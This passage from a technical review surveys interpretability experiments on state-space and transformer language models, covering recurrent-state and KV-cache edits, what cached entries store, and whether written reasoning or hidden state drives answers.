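Starting from (2, 1), every edit favours Brazil. Starting from (−2, 1), projection transfer and coordinate exchange make Brazil weaker, and only sign-guarded steering makes it stronger. But sign-guarded steering also pushes the amount of Canada further from zero, from −2 to −4. Repeated edits of this kind could produce an off-distribution state.

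### Making the model name a concept

In the simplest test, the model answered a prompt such as "Name a country". If it would normally say "Canada", the researchers tried to replace that with a country outside its top ten answers, such as Brazil. They counted the edit as a success if the new country entered the top five. They edited the middle half of the blocks at every token of the prompt. The table also includes Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers.

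| Model | State: projection transfer | State: coordinate exchange | State: sign-guarded | Residual stream: sign-guarded | Both: sign-guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 7% | 7% | 65% | 93% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 87% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 | 16% | 1% | 91% | 98% | 93% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 1% | 0% | 79% | 97% | 100% |

Random edits of the same size as the sign-guarded state edits succeeded less than 3% of the time. With only projection transfer and coordinate exchange, Wang and Reid might have concluded that Mamba-2's state barely influences its answers, even though the lens reads that state well.

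Sign-guarded edits may work better partly because they are larger, since repeated pushes in the same direction add up. To check whether direction matters too, Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2's state much smaller edits of a fixed relative size. The target word entered the top five in only 49 of 335 trials, but it rose in the ranking in 332 and fell in none. When they reversed the full-sized edits, the word fell in all 335.

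These results show that editing the state can steer the next word, but they are weaker evidence about memory because the researchers also edited the state at the last token, where the block can read out the change immediately. Editing only earlier tokens' states would show more clearly whether the model carries the new concept forward.

In another experiment, Wang and Reid inserted a word into the state while the model read a question about whether it detected an "injected thought". They then supplied the start of an answer, ending with "The thought is about the word". Nemotron completed it correctly in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, but Mamba-2 did so in only 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 never did. Inserting the word into the residual stream worked 6 times in Mamba-3 and never in the others. The state therefore seems to carry an inserted word better than the residual stream does in some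 models, although the insertions were eight times the size of an average activation.

### Making the model use a concept

It is easier to make a model name a concept than reason with it. In a two-hop question, the model must identify an intermediate concept and then use it to find the answer. If Einstein is replaced with Newton in a question about a physicist's first name, the model should answer "Isaac". After sign-guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream, all three Mamba models and Nemotron answered "Newton" instead.

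This was the usual result of such edits. The table shows how many of 90 two-hop questions led to each outcome.

| Model | Correct without edits | New answer: exchange in both | New answer: sign-guarded in both | New answer: sign-guarded in state only | Edited concept as output: sign-guarded in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 74 |
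| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 73 |

The low success rates partly reflect the models' limited ability to answer the original questions. The last column suggests that a strong edit may also force a word into the output before the model can use it to find the answer, because the lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say that word. Wang and Reid's data don't establish that this is the cause.

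The clearest example is Mamba-3, which gave the requested answer to 16 questions after sign-guarded edits to its state alone, including one that it had answered that way without any edit. When the researchers also edited the residual stream, it gave the requested answer to none. In 11 of the 16 cases, it instead answered with the concept that the edit had introduced. For example, one edit replaced an elephant with a snake, and the requested answer was "tongue". Editing the state alone produced "tongue", but the combined edit produced "snake".

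Editing the residual stream alone also produced no requested answers, and in 63 of 90 cases the model named the edited concept. The residual edit therefore seems to override the state edit. It doesn't appear to do so with projection transfer, where Mamba-3 gave 12 requested answers after state edits, 3 after residual edits and 14 after both. Researchers who edit both places should also test each one separately.

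### Amplifying a layer

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a layer that limits performance and multiplied many of its activations by fixed factors, an approach that doesn't require knowing what the activations represent. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, they multiplied 435 of layer 20's 768 activation components by 5 and another 155 by 2. They report that this method improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

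The evidence that layer 20 is a bottleneck is weaker. On an instruction-following benchmark, amplifying layer 20 gave 72.5% accuracy, the same as no amplification, while amplifying nearby layers lowered it. This shows that layer 20 tolerates amplification better than nearby layers do, but not that amplification helps. Because the method amplifies most of the layer at once, it also can't show which remembered facts the model uses.

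### Models that also have attention

Hybrid models complicate state edits because their attention layers keep a KV cache. Wang and Reid's lenses for Nemotron don't read this cache, and their state edits don't overwrite what it has already stored. The model may therefore still have access to the original concept.

To separate the roles of the two memories, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, combined the KV cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. Each text contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. In the smaller Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models, at least 98% of answers used the dictionary entry from the text that produced the KV cache and the language specified in the text that produced the recurrent state. In a 34-billion-parameter Falcon model, about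 71% did.

With only the KV cache kept, the models almost never followed the language instruction, although one Qwen model could still name the requested language 90% of the time. With only the recurrent state kept, the models usually followed the instruction but almost never retrieved an exact dictionary entry.

Such experiments can fail without an error message. Many implementations ignore a restored recurrent state if the next input contains more than one token. In one model, Afendulev and colleagues found that restoring the state had no effect on the output scores until they fed in the text one token at a time. A control that takes both the recurrent state and the KV cache from the same text can miss this fault, because the KV cache alone may be enough to produce the right answer.

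The recurrent state can help retrieve facts. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave hybrid models stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball was. At the last token, they replaced the recurrent states in every layer after the last attention layer, so no remaining attention layer could look up the original fact.

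The replacement states came from a similar story with a different question, whose answer was "hall". In the first version of that story, Alice was in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and in the second their locations were swapped. In four of seven hybrids, states from the second version raised the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" compared with states from the first. The increase was largest in Nemotron-H, at a factor of 2.7. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06, so the model was using the specific fact that the question required.

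This memory intervention changed a stored fact, using states that the model had produced itself, rather than pushing the model to say a chosen word. The model then used the new fact in a two-hop question. The effect rarely changed the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" well ahead. An experiment that counts only exact answers, like that of Afendulev and colleagues, could miss such an effect. The effect also varies between closely related models. Kale and colleagues found it in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 but not in the 12-billion-parameter model from which NVIDIA had derived the smaller one.

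## What a language model writes into its KV cache as it reads

Unlike a recurrent state, a KV cache lets a researcher change what the model stored for a single word. The effect on the answer depends on whether the model has already stored a conclusion in the entries for later words or looks up the facts when the question arrives. One experiment from 2026 supports the first possibility and another supports the second, although both used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

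### Changing one fact in a customer-service prompt

Li gave models a rule and a fact that decides how the rule applies. In one example, the rule lets the model cancel only pending orders, and the fact is the order's status. Li then changed the status from "pending" to "shipped" in the cache, which should change the model's action from cancelling to refusing.

One of the prompts has about 958 tokens. It starts with the customer's account role, followed by a rule about what each role may do, thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools, a request for a refund and an instruction to choose the next tool. The role, which is the changeable fact or "field" in this prompt, takes up only two tokens. Li compared four versions of the cache, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

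| Version of the cache | Entries for the field | Entries after the field | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 (by definition) |
| Field only | New | Old | −0.028 |
| Everything downstream | New | Recomputed | 1.0 |
| Clean recomputation | New | New | 1 (by definition) |

A score of 0 means the model acts on the old value, and a score of 1 means it acts on the new one. The third version had to score about 1, because tokens before the field can't depend on it and everything else is up to date. That result mainly confirms the code works.

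The field-only score is surprising because the model still acts on the old value, even though the cache contains both the new value and the rule. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.005 and Mistral-7B scored 0.137, so Li's summary that the field drives less than 1% of the decision is too strong for Mistral.

Li's explanation is that the model works out what the field implies while it reads the prompt, and stores the conclusion, which Li calls a note, in the keys and values of later tokens. When the model chooses an action, it reads these notes instead of going back to the field.

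### Do the later entries hold a conclusion?

The later entries might instead hold copies of the field, which the model combines with the rule only at the end. To test this, Li kept the field the same and reversed the rule by changing one word, which named the role whose requests the model must pass to a human. Copying the entries after that word from one prompt into the other transferred the whole decision (0.998 to 1.009 in three models), while copying only the entries for the changed word transferred none of it (−0.007 to 0.007).

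The later entries must therefore hold more than copies of the field. But they could hold copies of the changed rule word, and the model could compare these with the field at the end. Another experiment makes this less likely, at least for Llama. In its prompts, the right action depends on whether the field and the rule word match, so neither predicts it alone. Li computed the average difference in activations between the two conclusions at one later token, then transferred only the component along this difference from one run to another. This recovered 0.22–0.23 of the decision in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was weaker in Gemma (0.10) and Mistral (0.07) and close to zero in Qwen3-8B.

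The order of the layers fits too, since the model must write a note in a lower layer than the one where it reads the note. Probes could decode the conclusion from later tokens about a third of the way up the network, and the answer at the final token became fixed about three quarters of the way up.

Li also measured how widely the conclusion is spread across positions. Copying the eight later positions with the largest individual effects recovered 0.74–0.79 of the decision in the Llama and Qwen models, while copying eight random ones recovered at most 0.035. The most influential positions include the punctuation at the end of the rule and some words of the final instruction. In Gemma and Mistral, which Li tested on a slightly different task, copying eight random positions recovered about half of the decision, so the information seems less concentrated there.

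Eight positions are enough only if their new entries come from a fully up-to-date run. Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, compared two ways of updating the same positions in a related task. Copying the eight most influential positions from a clean run recovered 0.92–0.97 of the difference between the old and new answers, while recomputing them inside the stale cache recovered only 0.01–0.21. A recomputed position attends to its stale neighbours and takes in the old information again. Patching therefore shows which entries can change the answer when replaced with correct ones, but not which entries an engineer needs to recompute.

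Li also made the field and the notes conflict by keeping the cache entries up to and including the field and taking the later entries from a run with the opposite conclusion. The three models followed the later entries almost completely (0.98–1.02), even though the contradicting field was still in the cache. Replacing the later entries with ones from a different prompt that led to the same conclusion barely affected the decision.

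In one clear exception, Li found that editing the field alone recovered 0.25–0.63 of the change when the task was only to look up the field's value. Editing the field works better when the model doesn't have to draw a conclusion from it.

### Why written reasoning makes the small edit work

The field-only edit succeeded every time when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before acting, and never when it didn't. Each token the model writes attends to the cache, so when the reasoning turns to the account role, the new tokens can read the field's edited entries and the model can apply the rule again. The new conclusion then appears in the text and in new cache entries, where the final decision can use it.

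In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the field-only edit, compared with 249 after a clean reading of the same prompt. A conflict between the old notes and the new value may explain the extra length, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

An engineer can also leave the old entries alone and append a line that states the new value. In Li's tests on Qwen3-8B, this produced the right action in all eight tasks without any written reasoning. But telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the right action to 0.81. Like written reasoning, the appended line works because it gives the model tokens that it hasn't processed under the old value.

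### Training a second reader for the same cache

Li's experiments show which entries a model relies on. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, studied what the entries contain, including information the model doesn't normally use. In their main task, a prompt lists the contents of several boxes, such as the needle in Box F. It continues with "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B" and then a question about what Box F contains. The swap line names two boxes but no objects.

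Wu and Shomali divided the work between a writer and a reader:

- The writer is the original model. It reads the description of the boxes and the swap line, and fills the KV cache. Its weights never change.
- The reader is the same model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which is active only while the model processes the question and answer. The reader can attend to the swap line and the general instructions, but not to the lines that say what is in the boxes.

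Training changes only the adapter, so it can't put new information into the cache. If the reader reliably names the right object, it must have gotten that information from the swap line's entries.

The three models named the right object at most 6% of the time before training and 75–100% of the time after it. Wu and Shomali also trained control readers on the same examples without hiding any lines. These readers scored at most 25% when the descriptions were then hidden. The improvement therefore comes from practice at reading the swap line alone, not just from practice at the task.

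A similar task with program variables helped locate the information. Trained readers answered 61–69% of new questions correctly when they could see the swap line, but about 5% when they could see only a comment after it, although the writer had read more text by then. So the swap line's entries hold specific information about the boxes or variables, most of which the original model can't retrieve from there.

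### An address and a value

To find out what the original model does use this line for, Wu and Shomali copied the line's cache from one prompt into another. Both prompts assign the same values to four variables, but the operation reads a different variable in each.

| Prompt | a | b | c | d | Operation | New value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 14 | 18 | 20 | 11 | a = b + 1 | 19 |
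| Donor | 14 | 18 | 20 | 11 | a = c + 1 | 21 |

The researchers put the donor's entries for the operation line into the recipient's cache and asked for the value of `a`. The untrained model gave the donor's answer, 21 in this example, on 64.2% of 120 items of this kind, compared with 0.8% without the transplant.

The number 21 could have come from the transplanted entries, or the model could have used those entries to find c and then read its value from the line "c = 20". To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and Shomali hid that line, and the model never answered 21. The model had therefore used the transplanted entries to locate the line and computed the sum from the value there. Wu and Shomali call this use of the cache "routing".

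An experiment with swapped variables gave a similar result. The donor and recipient had different values, and the original values were visible. After the transplant, the untrained model applied the swap to the recipient's values in 82% of cases and reported the donor's result in 1.3%. The opposite happened in Li's false-note test, where the models followed the later entries even when an earlier fact contradicted them.

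Wu and Shomali changed b to 22 in the donor, which made the donor's answer 23, and hid all four lines of values from the reader. Only "a = b + 1" was visible, so the reader could get 23 only from the transplanted cache. Three trained readers answered 23 on 47–51% of items, compared with 12% for the untrained model. Without the transplant, the trained readers did so on at most 5%. Wu and Shomali call the stored value the payload.

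The payload came from a single token, the "b" in "a = b + 1", and mainly from its keys and values in layers 12 to 15. Transplanting only this token worked as well as transplanting the whole line. The untrained model stores its address there too. In a related version of the task, overwriting this token in layers 12 to 15 cut the untrained model's accuracy from 99% to 24%.

This payload is the value of b, not the answer. When the researchers asked the trained readers for b after the transplant, they gave 22 about half the time. The readers therefore seem to have retrieved 22 and added 1 when the question arrived. This is partly because the model reads "a" before "b", so the entries for "a" can't reflect the value of b. The model could have stored the result on "+ 1", but transplanting those tokens had no effect.

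Like a probe, a trained reader can reveal information that the original model doesn't use. It may also compute something new from the entries, as Wu and Shomali acknowledge of their adapter. Readers trained on numbers from 10 to 25 got only 3–17% of answers right for numbers from 30 to 45. A reader trained on three box operations failed on every example of a fourth. So a reader can learn to recover the value from the entries, but the entries may not store it in a general form.

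### How a model finds an answer at question time

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) distinguish an address from a payload in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, short stories about characters and their beliefs. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes is in hers.

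Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels people, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear. It attaches the labels for Bob and his container to "beer", and those for Carla and her container to "coffee", where they act as addresses. When the question mentions Carla and her container, their labels reach the final token and serve as a pointer to the matching address. The model uses this pointer first to find which drink it needs (the second one) and then to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call this mechanism a lookback.

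An experiment tested this account by copying the residual stream at the final token from a second story, in which Carla and her container came first and the drink was tea. If the copied vector held the answer, the model would output "tea". If it held an instruction to fetch the first drink, the model would retrieve "beer" from the original story. Copies in layers 34–52 produced "beer", and copies after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore determined which drink to fetch well before the layers where it retrieved the word.

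Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they can't predict the question. A story with many people and objects permits many questions, so storing every answer in advance would be wasteful. Storing labelled facts lets the model answer whichever question comes.

Models seem to handle swaps in a similar way. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) examined how a model tracks a story in which Box R has a rabbit, Box S has a sock, and the two boxes swap contents. The model could update its record of both boxes at once, or it could keep the original record and, when asked about Box R, look up what Box S had at the start. Their patching experiments support the second account. Information about the boxes passed through the swap line to the question, but the model fetched "sock" from where the story first mentioned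 it.

In another test, they copied only the attention patterns of some heads at the final token from a prompt with the boxes in a different order. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the score of the object at the newly selected place by 6.79 and that of the object named in the other prompt by only 0.26. The pattern determines which positions the heads read from, and the object comes from the recipient's own cache.

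Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used longer stories with seven boxes and several operations, such as putting an object into a box or removing one. They trained probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. For objects that the story mentioned, probes trained to identify which box each was in were less than 30% accurate, where guessing would give about 12%. Probes trained to detect only whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, where guessing would give about 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts once it has read which box the question is about, rather than keeping a running account of all the boxes.

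These probes can't rule out a running account spread over many tokens. Tang and colleagues also tried and failed to decode updated contents from the tokens of the operations, but their probes were simple linear classifiers. The trained readers of Wu and Shomali recovered related information from such tokens in other models.

The model in Tang and colleagues' study does store removals as it reads them. When it reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it puts a mark on the word "jar" that makes it less likely to name the jar later. Erasing the mark at that word brought the jar back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number did not. The mark therefore applies to the object regardless of the box, so Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly leave out an object after reading an instruction to remove it from a different box. If a hat is in Box 3 and the story says to remove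 the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. When asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84% of such stories, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

### When models store a conclusion early

The choice of model can't be the main cause of the contrast between stored conclusions and later lookup, because Li's experiments and Wu and Shomali's both include Llama-3.1-8B. However, Wu and Shomali compressed the model's weights to 4 bits and didn't run a control for the compression. The tasks also differ in several ways at once.

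One difference is whether the model has already seen the question. Li's prompts include the customer's request and an instruction to choose a tool, and some of the most influential entries belong to that instruction. Some of what looks like an early conclusion may therefore have formed after the model knew what it had to decide. In Wu and Shomali's task, the model reads the question only after the researchers have edited the cache.

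This can't be the full explanation, though, because Mao and colleagues found stored conclusions in prompts that didn't yet contain a question. In their task, one record assigns alias A to an item, and a table just below it lists the values of A (4471) and B (8730). The researchers changed the alias to B in the cache and then asked for the value of the item's alias. If the model looked up the value only after the question, updating the alias should have been enough. Instead, updating the alias along with 32 random later tokens recovered at most 0.08 of the change. Updating the alias and the 32 tokens right after it, which cover most or all of the table, recovered 0.94–1.01. When the question asked for a fact that the researchers had changed directly, updating that fact was enough.

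| Task | What follows the original fact | What the untrained model follows |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule to an order or account (Li) | A rule that turns the fact into an action, then the request | The later entries, almost entirely |
| Looking up an alias (Mao and colleagues) | A table row that the alias selects | The later entries, almost entirely |
| Stating the fact itself (Mao and colleagues) | Nothing that uses the fact | The fact's own entries |
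| Swapping two variables (Wu and Shomali) | One line that names the variables | The original values |

The pattern suggests that a model stores a conclusion early when later text uses the fact. As the model reads the rule or the table row, it attends to the earlier fact, combines the two, and keeps the result in the later text's entries. Mao and colleagues' distance test supports this, because the information moved with the table that used it. When they moved the table 250 or more tokens away from the alias, 61–71% of the beneficial effect of clean entries came from those in the table and at most 3% came from those in the block around the alias.

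Li found further support by preventing the model from combining two facts. One line of a user's profile named the setting that governed a decision, and another gave that setting's value. The model's decision agreed with a full recomputation 76% of the time when both lines were in one block, but only 46% of the time when they were processed in separate blocks, so that the second couldn't attend to the first. In a different model, separating two independent facts in the same way caused a drop of only 4 points.

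A model can use such entries without further training. Wu and Shomali let Llama-3.1-8B read a multiple-choice question and its answer choices, then hid the question. The model still chose correctly 59.9% of the time, close to the 63.8% it scored with the question visible. It scored 34.6% when it had read only the choices. Because the model could see the question when it read the choices, the entries for the choices contained much of what it needed to answer.

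On this account, the model also writes early notes in the swap tasks, but they are less useful. When it reads the name "b", it retrieves information about b and stores it at that position, which is why trained readers can recover the value. It doesn't retrieve information about variables that the line doesn't mention, and Wu and Shomali's readers couldn't recover their values. But the value of b isn't yet the answer, whereas in Li's prompts the text between the fact and the decision is enough to determine the action, and the model has hundreds of tokens in which to store it.

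Other differences may contribute. Tang and colleagues suggest that models gain little from updating a running account when the story names every object and operation explicitly, because they can copy the object's name later. Li's tasks have a choice between two actions, while a story about seven boxes could prompt many different questions. This fits Prakash and colleagues' argument that storing every possible answer would be wasteful. None of these studies separately varied the number of possible questions, the position of the question and the text in between, so the account remains a hypothesis that fits the results.

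### Stored relations can outlast their source

If later text holds conclusions from earlier text, hiding the earlier text won't remove them. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Positions Are Not Facts*, using histories in which a fact changes. One history says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. If asked where the character's creator works, the model should answer Pixar when the question is about the present and Dark Horse when it is about the earlier records.

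The researchers hid the old creator record from the model, removing the link between Abe Sapien and Mignola. They either kept the later cache entries, which the model had computed with access to that record, or recomputed them without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 600 questions of each kind.

| Model | Past: later entries kept | Past: later entries recomputed | Present: later entries kept | Present: later entries recomputed |
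|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 84.2% | 95.7% |

When the later entries were kept, the models could usually still answer questions about the past, even though they could no longer read the record linking the character to its first creator. Recomputing those entries removed much of this ability. As a control, Zhou and colleagues moved the existing entries to new positions without recomputing them, which changed accuracy on these questions by at most 1.2 percentage points. The models had processed the text before they saw any question, so they must have stored the old relation as they read.

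The same entries made the two Qwen models worse at answering questions about the present. Their scores on these questions rose by 7 and 12 points after recomputation. Llama's smaller gain may be due to chance. Whether an old entry helps or hurts therefore depends on the question, which comes after the model has written the entry.

Such notes can also carry private information into a cache that other people will use. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing stored caches, put a user's name before a passage and saved only the passage's keys and values. A model given only this saved cache occasionally stated the name when asked, although the passage didn't contain it. *KV-Repurpose* doesn't report how often this happened, but it now leaves out all user-specific text when it creates a cache for reuse.

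## Whether written reasoning or hidden state carries a model forward

A language model that reasons in writing records its progress in both the words it writes and the keys and values it caches for them. Suppose it writes "12" as an intermediate result and then has to add 5. It may use only the number it wrote. But the cached entries for "12" can hold much more, such as an early guess at the final answer, and the model may use that too.

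Observation alone can't show whether a model relies on its written reasoning or its hidden state, because in an unedited transformer the text fully determines the cached state. Researchers have to make the two differ at a chosen step. If they change a written "12" to "13" and let the model recompute its state, a different answer shows that the change mattered, but not whether the text or the state was responsible, since both changed. If they instead keep the "12" and copy in the state behind a "13" from another run, any change in the answer must come from the state.

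Even then, a model that outputs 18 may have added 5 to the copied 13, or the copied state may already have contained the donor's final answer. Giving the two runs different next steps would distinguish these cases. If the recipient has to add 8, its own answer is 20 and the donor's is 18, but a model that continues from the copied 13 will output 21. The clearest results of this kind come from models that don't reason in words.

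### Two answers that start with the same digit

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked the language model Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it chose 17. When they raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29 at the last token before the answer, and removed the edit before the model processed anything further, it chose 15. The model writes each digit as a separate token, so both runs had the same text up to and including the "1". The different second digit must therefore come from the key-value cache.

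The edit acts after layer 29's attention step, so it can change only that token's keys and values in layers 30 to 35. Huang and Liu swapped these keys and values between the edited and unedited runs and measured the log-odds of "7" over "5" as the next digit. The log-odds were +0.39 without the edit, which makes 7 about 1.5 times as likely as 5, and −0.03 with it.

| Entries swapped at the edited token | Share of the difference that moved |
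|---|---|
| Keys and values, layers 30–35 | 100% |
| Keys and values, layers 32–33 | about 68% |
| Values only, layers 32–33 | about 54% |
| Keys only, layers 32–33 | about 14% |

The full swap had to work because it replaces everything the edit could have changed. The partial swaps are more informative. Swapping the values had a much larger effect than swapping the keys, so the edit seems to work mainly by changing what the "1" receives from that token. The partial swaps don't fully separate content from attention, however, because either one can also change attention in later layers.

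These swaps also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Putting the unedited entries for layers 32–33 into the edited run raised the log-odds by 0.29 and restored the answer 17. Putting the edited entries into the unedited run lowered the log-odds by the same amount, but the answer stayed 17. Only the first swap changed the answer because the edited run had barely favored a different answer over 17.

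Huang and Liu chose this prompt because its answer switched. For the other 17 prompts in their set, the log-odds between 17 and 15 were at least 3 in absolute value, too far from a tie for an edit of this strength to switch the answer. On a new wording, the edit moved the log-odds of 7 over 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, and the model still output 17. So the state influences the answer beyond what the written digit does, but usually too little to change it.

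The neuron also seems to be an effective place to intervene, but not where the model normally keeps such information. When Huang and Liu copied the neuron's natural activation between runs in which the model had seen different earlier numbers, the output moved only about 0.1% of the way towards the donor run's output. Copying the cached keys and values of the earlier number moved it 75–90% of the way on a similar measure. None of this shows that the model had settled on "17" as a whole before it wrote the "1".

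### A rhyme chosen before its line

Poetry gives a more natural case of a state that may hold a word not yet written. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second line Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ends with "rabbit". They found that features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break. A feature is a pattern in the activations that a separate tool has linked to a concept. Suppressing one rhyme's feature at the line break and adding another's changed how the next line ended, but the same edit at other tokens had no effect.

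This shows that the model can use a rhyme placed at the line break, and the active features suggest that it puts one there itself. Other models may not do this. *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but patching that position had an effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The others kept using the first line's rhyme word, which remained in their cache.

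*What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering could alter planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a researcher's plan even if it does not normally make its own. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, in which the stored word must also influence the words that lead up to it. Models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead by that standard, although steering could induce some planning.

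### When the problem and the working disagree

When a model does arithmetic, its written steps include intermediate results that researchers can check. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked whether models work out the answer while reading the problem and then write down steps they don't use. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning. A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The model copies out the equations, writes "B=5", substitutes that into the first equation and ends with "A=6".

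Before the written reasoning began, probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B could identify A in 17.9% of problems and B in 50.5%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. During the reasoning, they reached 100% for both. Ordering the equations so that the model could calculate as it read made little difference to how often probes could identify the final answer before the reasoning began (21.6% of problems). Eight other models showed a similar pattern.

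The researchers then took hidden states from a donor run on a problem with different numbers and copied them into the recipient, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the recipient's text the same up to the tested token, and counted a success if that token became the donor's correct value. Patching the reasoning often changed the final answer, while patching the problem statement rarely did. The effect also depended on how recent the information was. When the model was about to complete "B=5", patching the "B=2+3" it had just written affected the result, but patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect.

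This is good evidence that the model uses its written steps, but weaker evidence that it had nothing stored earlier. When the researchers patched the problem, the forced text still contained the recipient's numbers, so the model had two conflicting versions of the problem and followed the nearer one. The probe results make it less likely that the model had an answer early, but probes can miss information stored in a more complex form.

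The patches also don't show whether the model uses the written digits or other information in the hidden states at those positions. In the lower layers, the state at a digit mostly represents the digit itself, so replacing that state is much like replacing the digit in the text. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states mix such features of the text with the results of calculation.

### Restarting reasoning that the prompt had ruled out

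Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether a single state from a reasoning run could help a model that had been told not to reason. For 1,319 school-level maths problems, they used a donor prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a recipient prompt that asked for only the final number. They copied the residual stream at one token of the written reasoning, in one layer, to the last token of the recipient prompt, then let the model write freely.

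Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of the 211 the model got wrong with written reasoning. The claim in the title is based on this result, but the figure counts a problem as solved if any token in any tested layer worked. If each patch had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 independent attempts would succeed 99% of the time.

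As a control, the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the replacements still led to the right answer. So the content of the states matters for most successful patches. But the researchers ran this control only on patches that had already worked, so it doesn't show how many problems random vectors would have solved with the same number of attempts.

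The model's outputs after a patch are more revealing. The table groups them by whether the copied state came from the first or last quarter of the donor's reasoning. The remaining outputs contained no usable answer or were mostly noise.

| Output after the patch | State from first quarter | State from last quarter | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
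| One short step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

When the model gave only a number, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without a patch. Most successes came when the patch made it show its working despite the instruction not to. By a rough calculation from these figures, such answers made up nine in ten successes with states from the first quarter and two in three with states from the last quarter.

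The copied state may therefore have carried little more than the donor's instruction to reason step by step, since the question was still in the recipient's prompt and the model could solve it from there. Consistent with this, when the model had room to write, copying the state from one well-chosen place early in the reasoning let it solve up to 80% of the problems, close to its usual accuracy with written reasoning. A useful control would be to copy a state from reasoning about a different question. If that worked nearly as well, the copied state would be triggering step-by-step reasoning rather than 'supplying' the content of that reasoning.

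The same explanation could apply to the problems the model first got wrong. A patch that restarts the reasoning gives the model another attempt, which will sometimes go better than the original. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, which left little room for new working, states from the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer. Some late states may therefore hold the answer or something close to it. In those cases, the patch would supply a result rather than show that the model had carried out a missing step.

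### Correct and wrong runs of one prompt

Copying between two runs of the same prompt avoids the problem of conflicting instructions. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two false continuations. For example, it sometimes continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with "Naypyidaw", which is correct, and sometimes with "Yangon".

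Akarlar then copied the residual stream at one layer between correct and wrong runs, just after the first generated token. At the most effective layer for each direction, copying from a wrong run made 87.5% of correct runs wrong, while copying from a correct run fixed only 33.3% of wrong ones. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, is like a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave.

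A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that merely disturbing a correct run could return it to the model's usual result, a wrong or unclear answer. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without any patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. Ruling out this explanation would require copying states between correct runs and counting how many went wrong. The paper reports controls only for patches into wrong runs, where a state from a different prompt or from another wrong run fixed 12.5% of runs.

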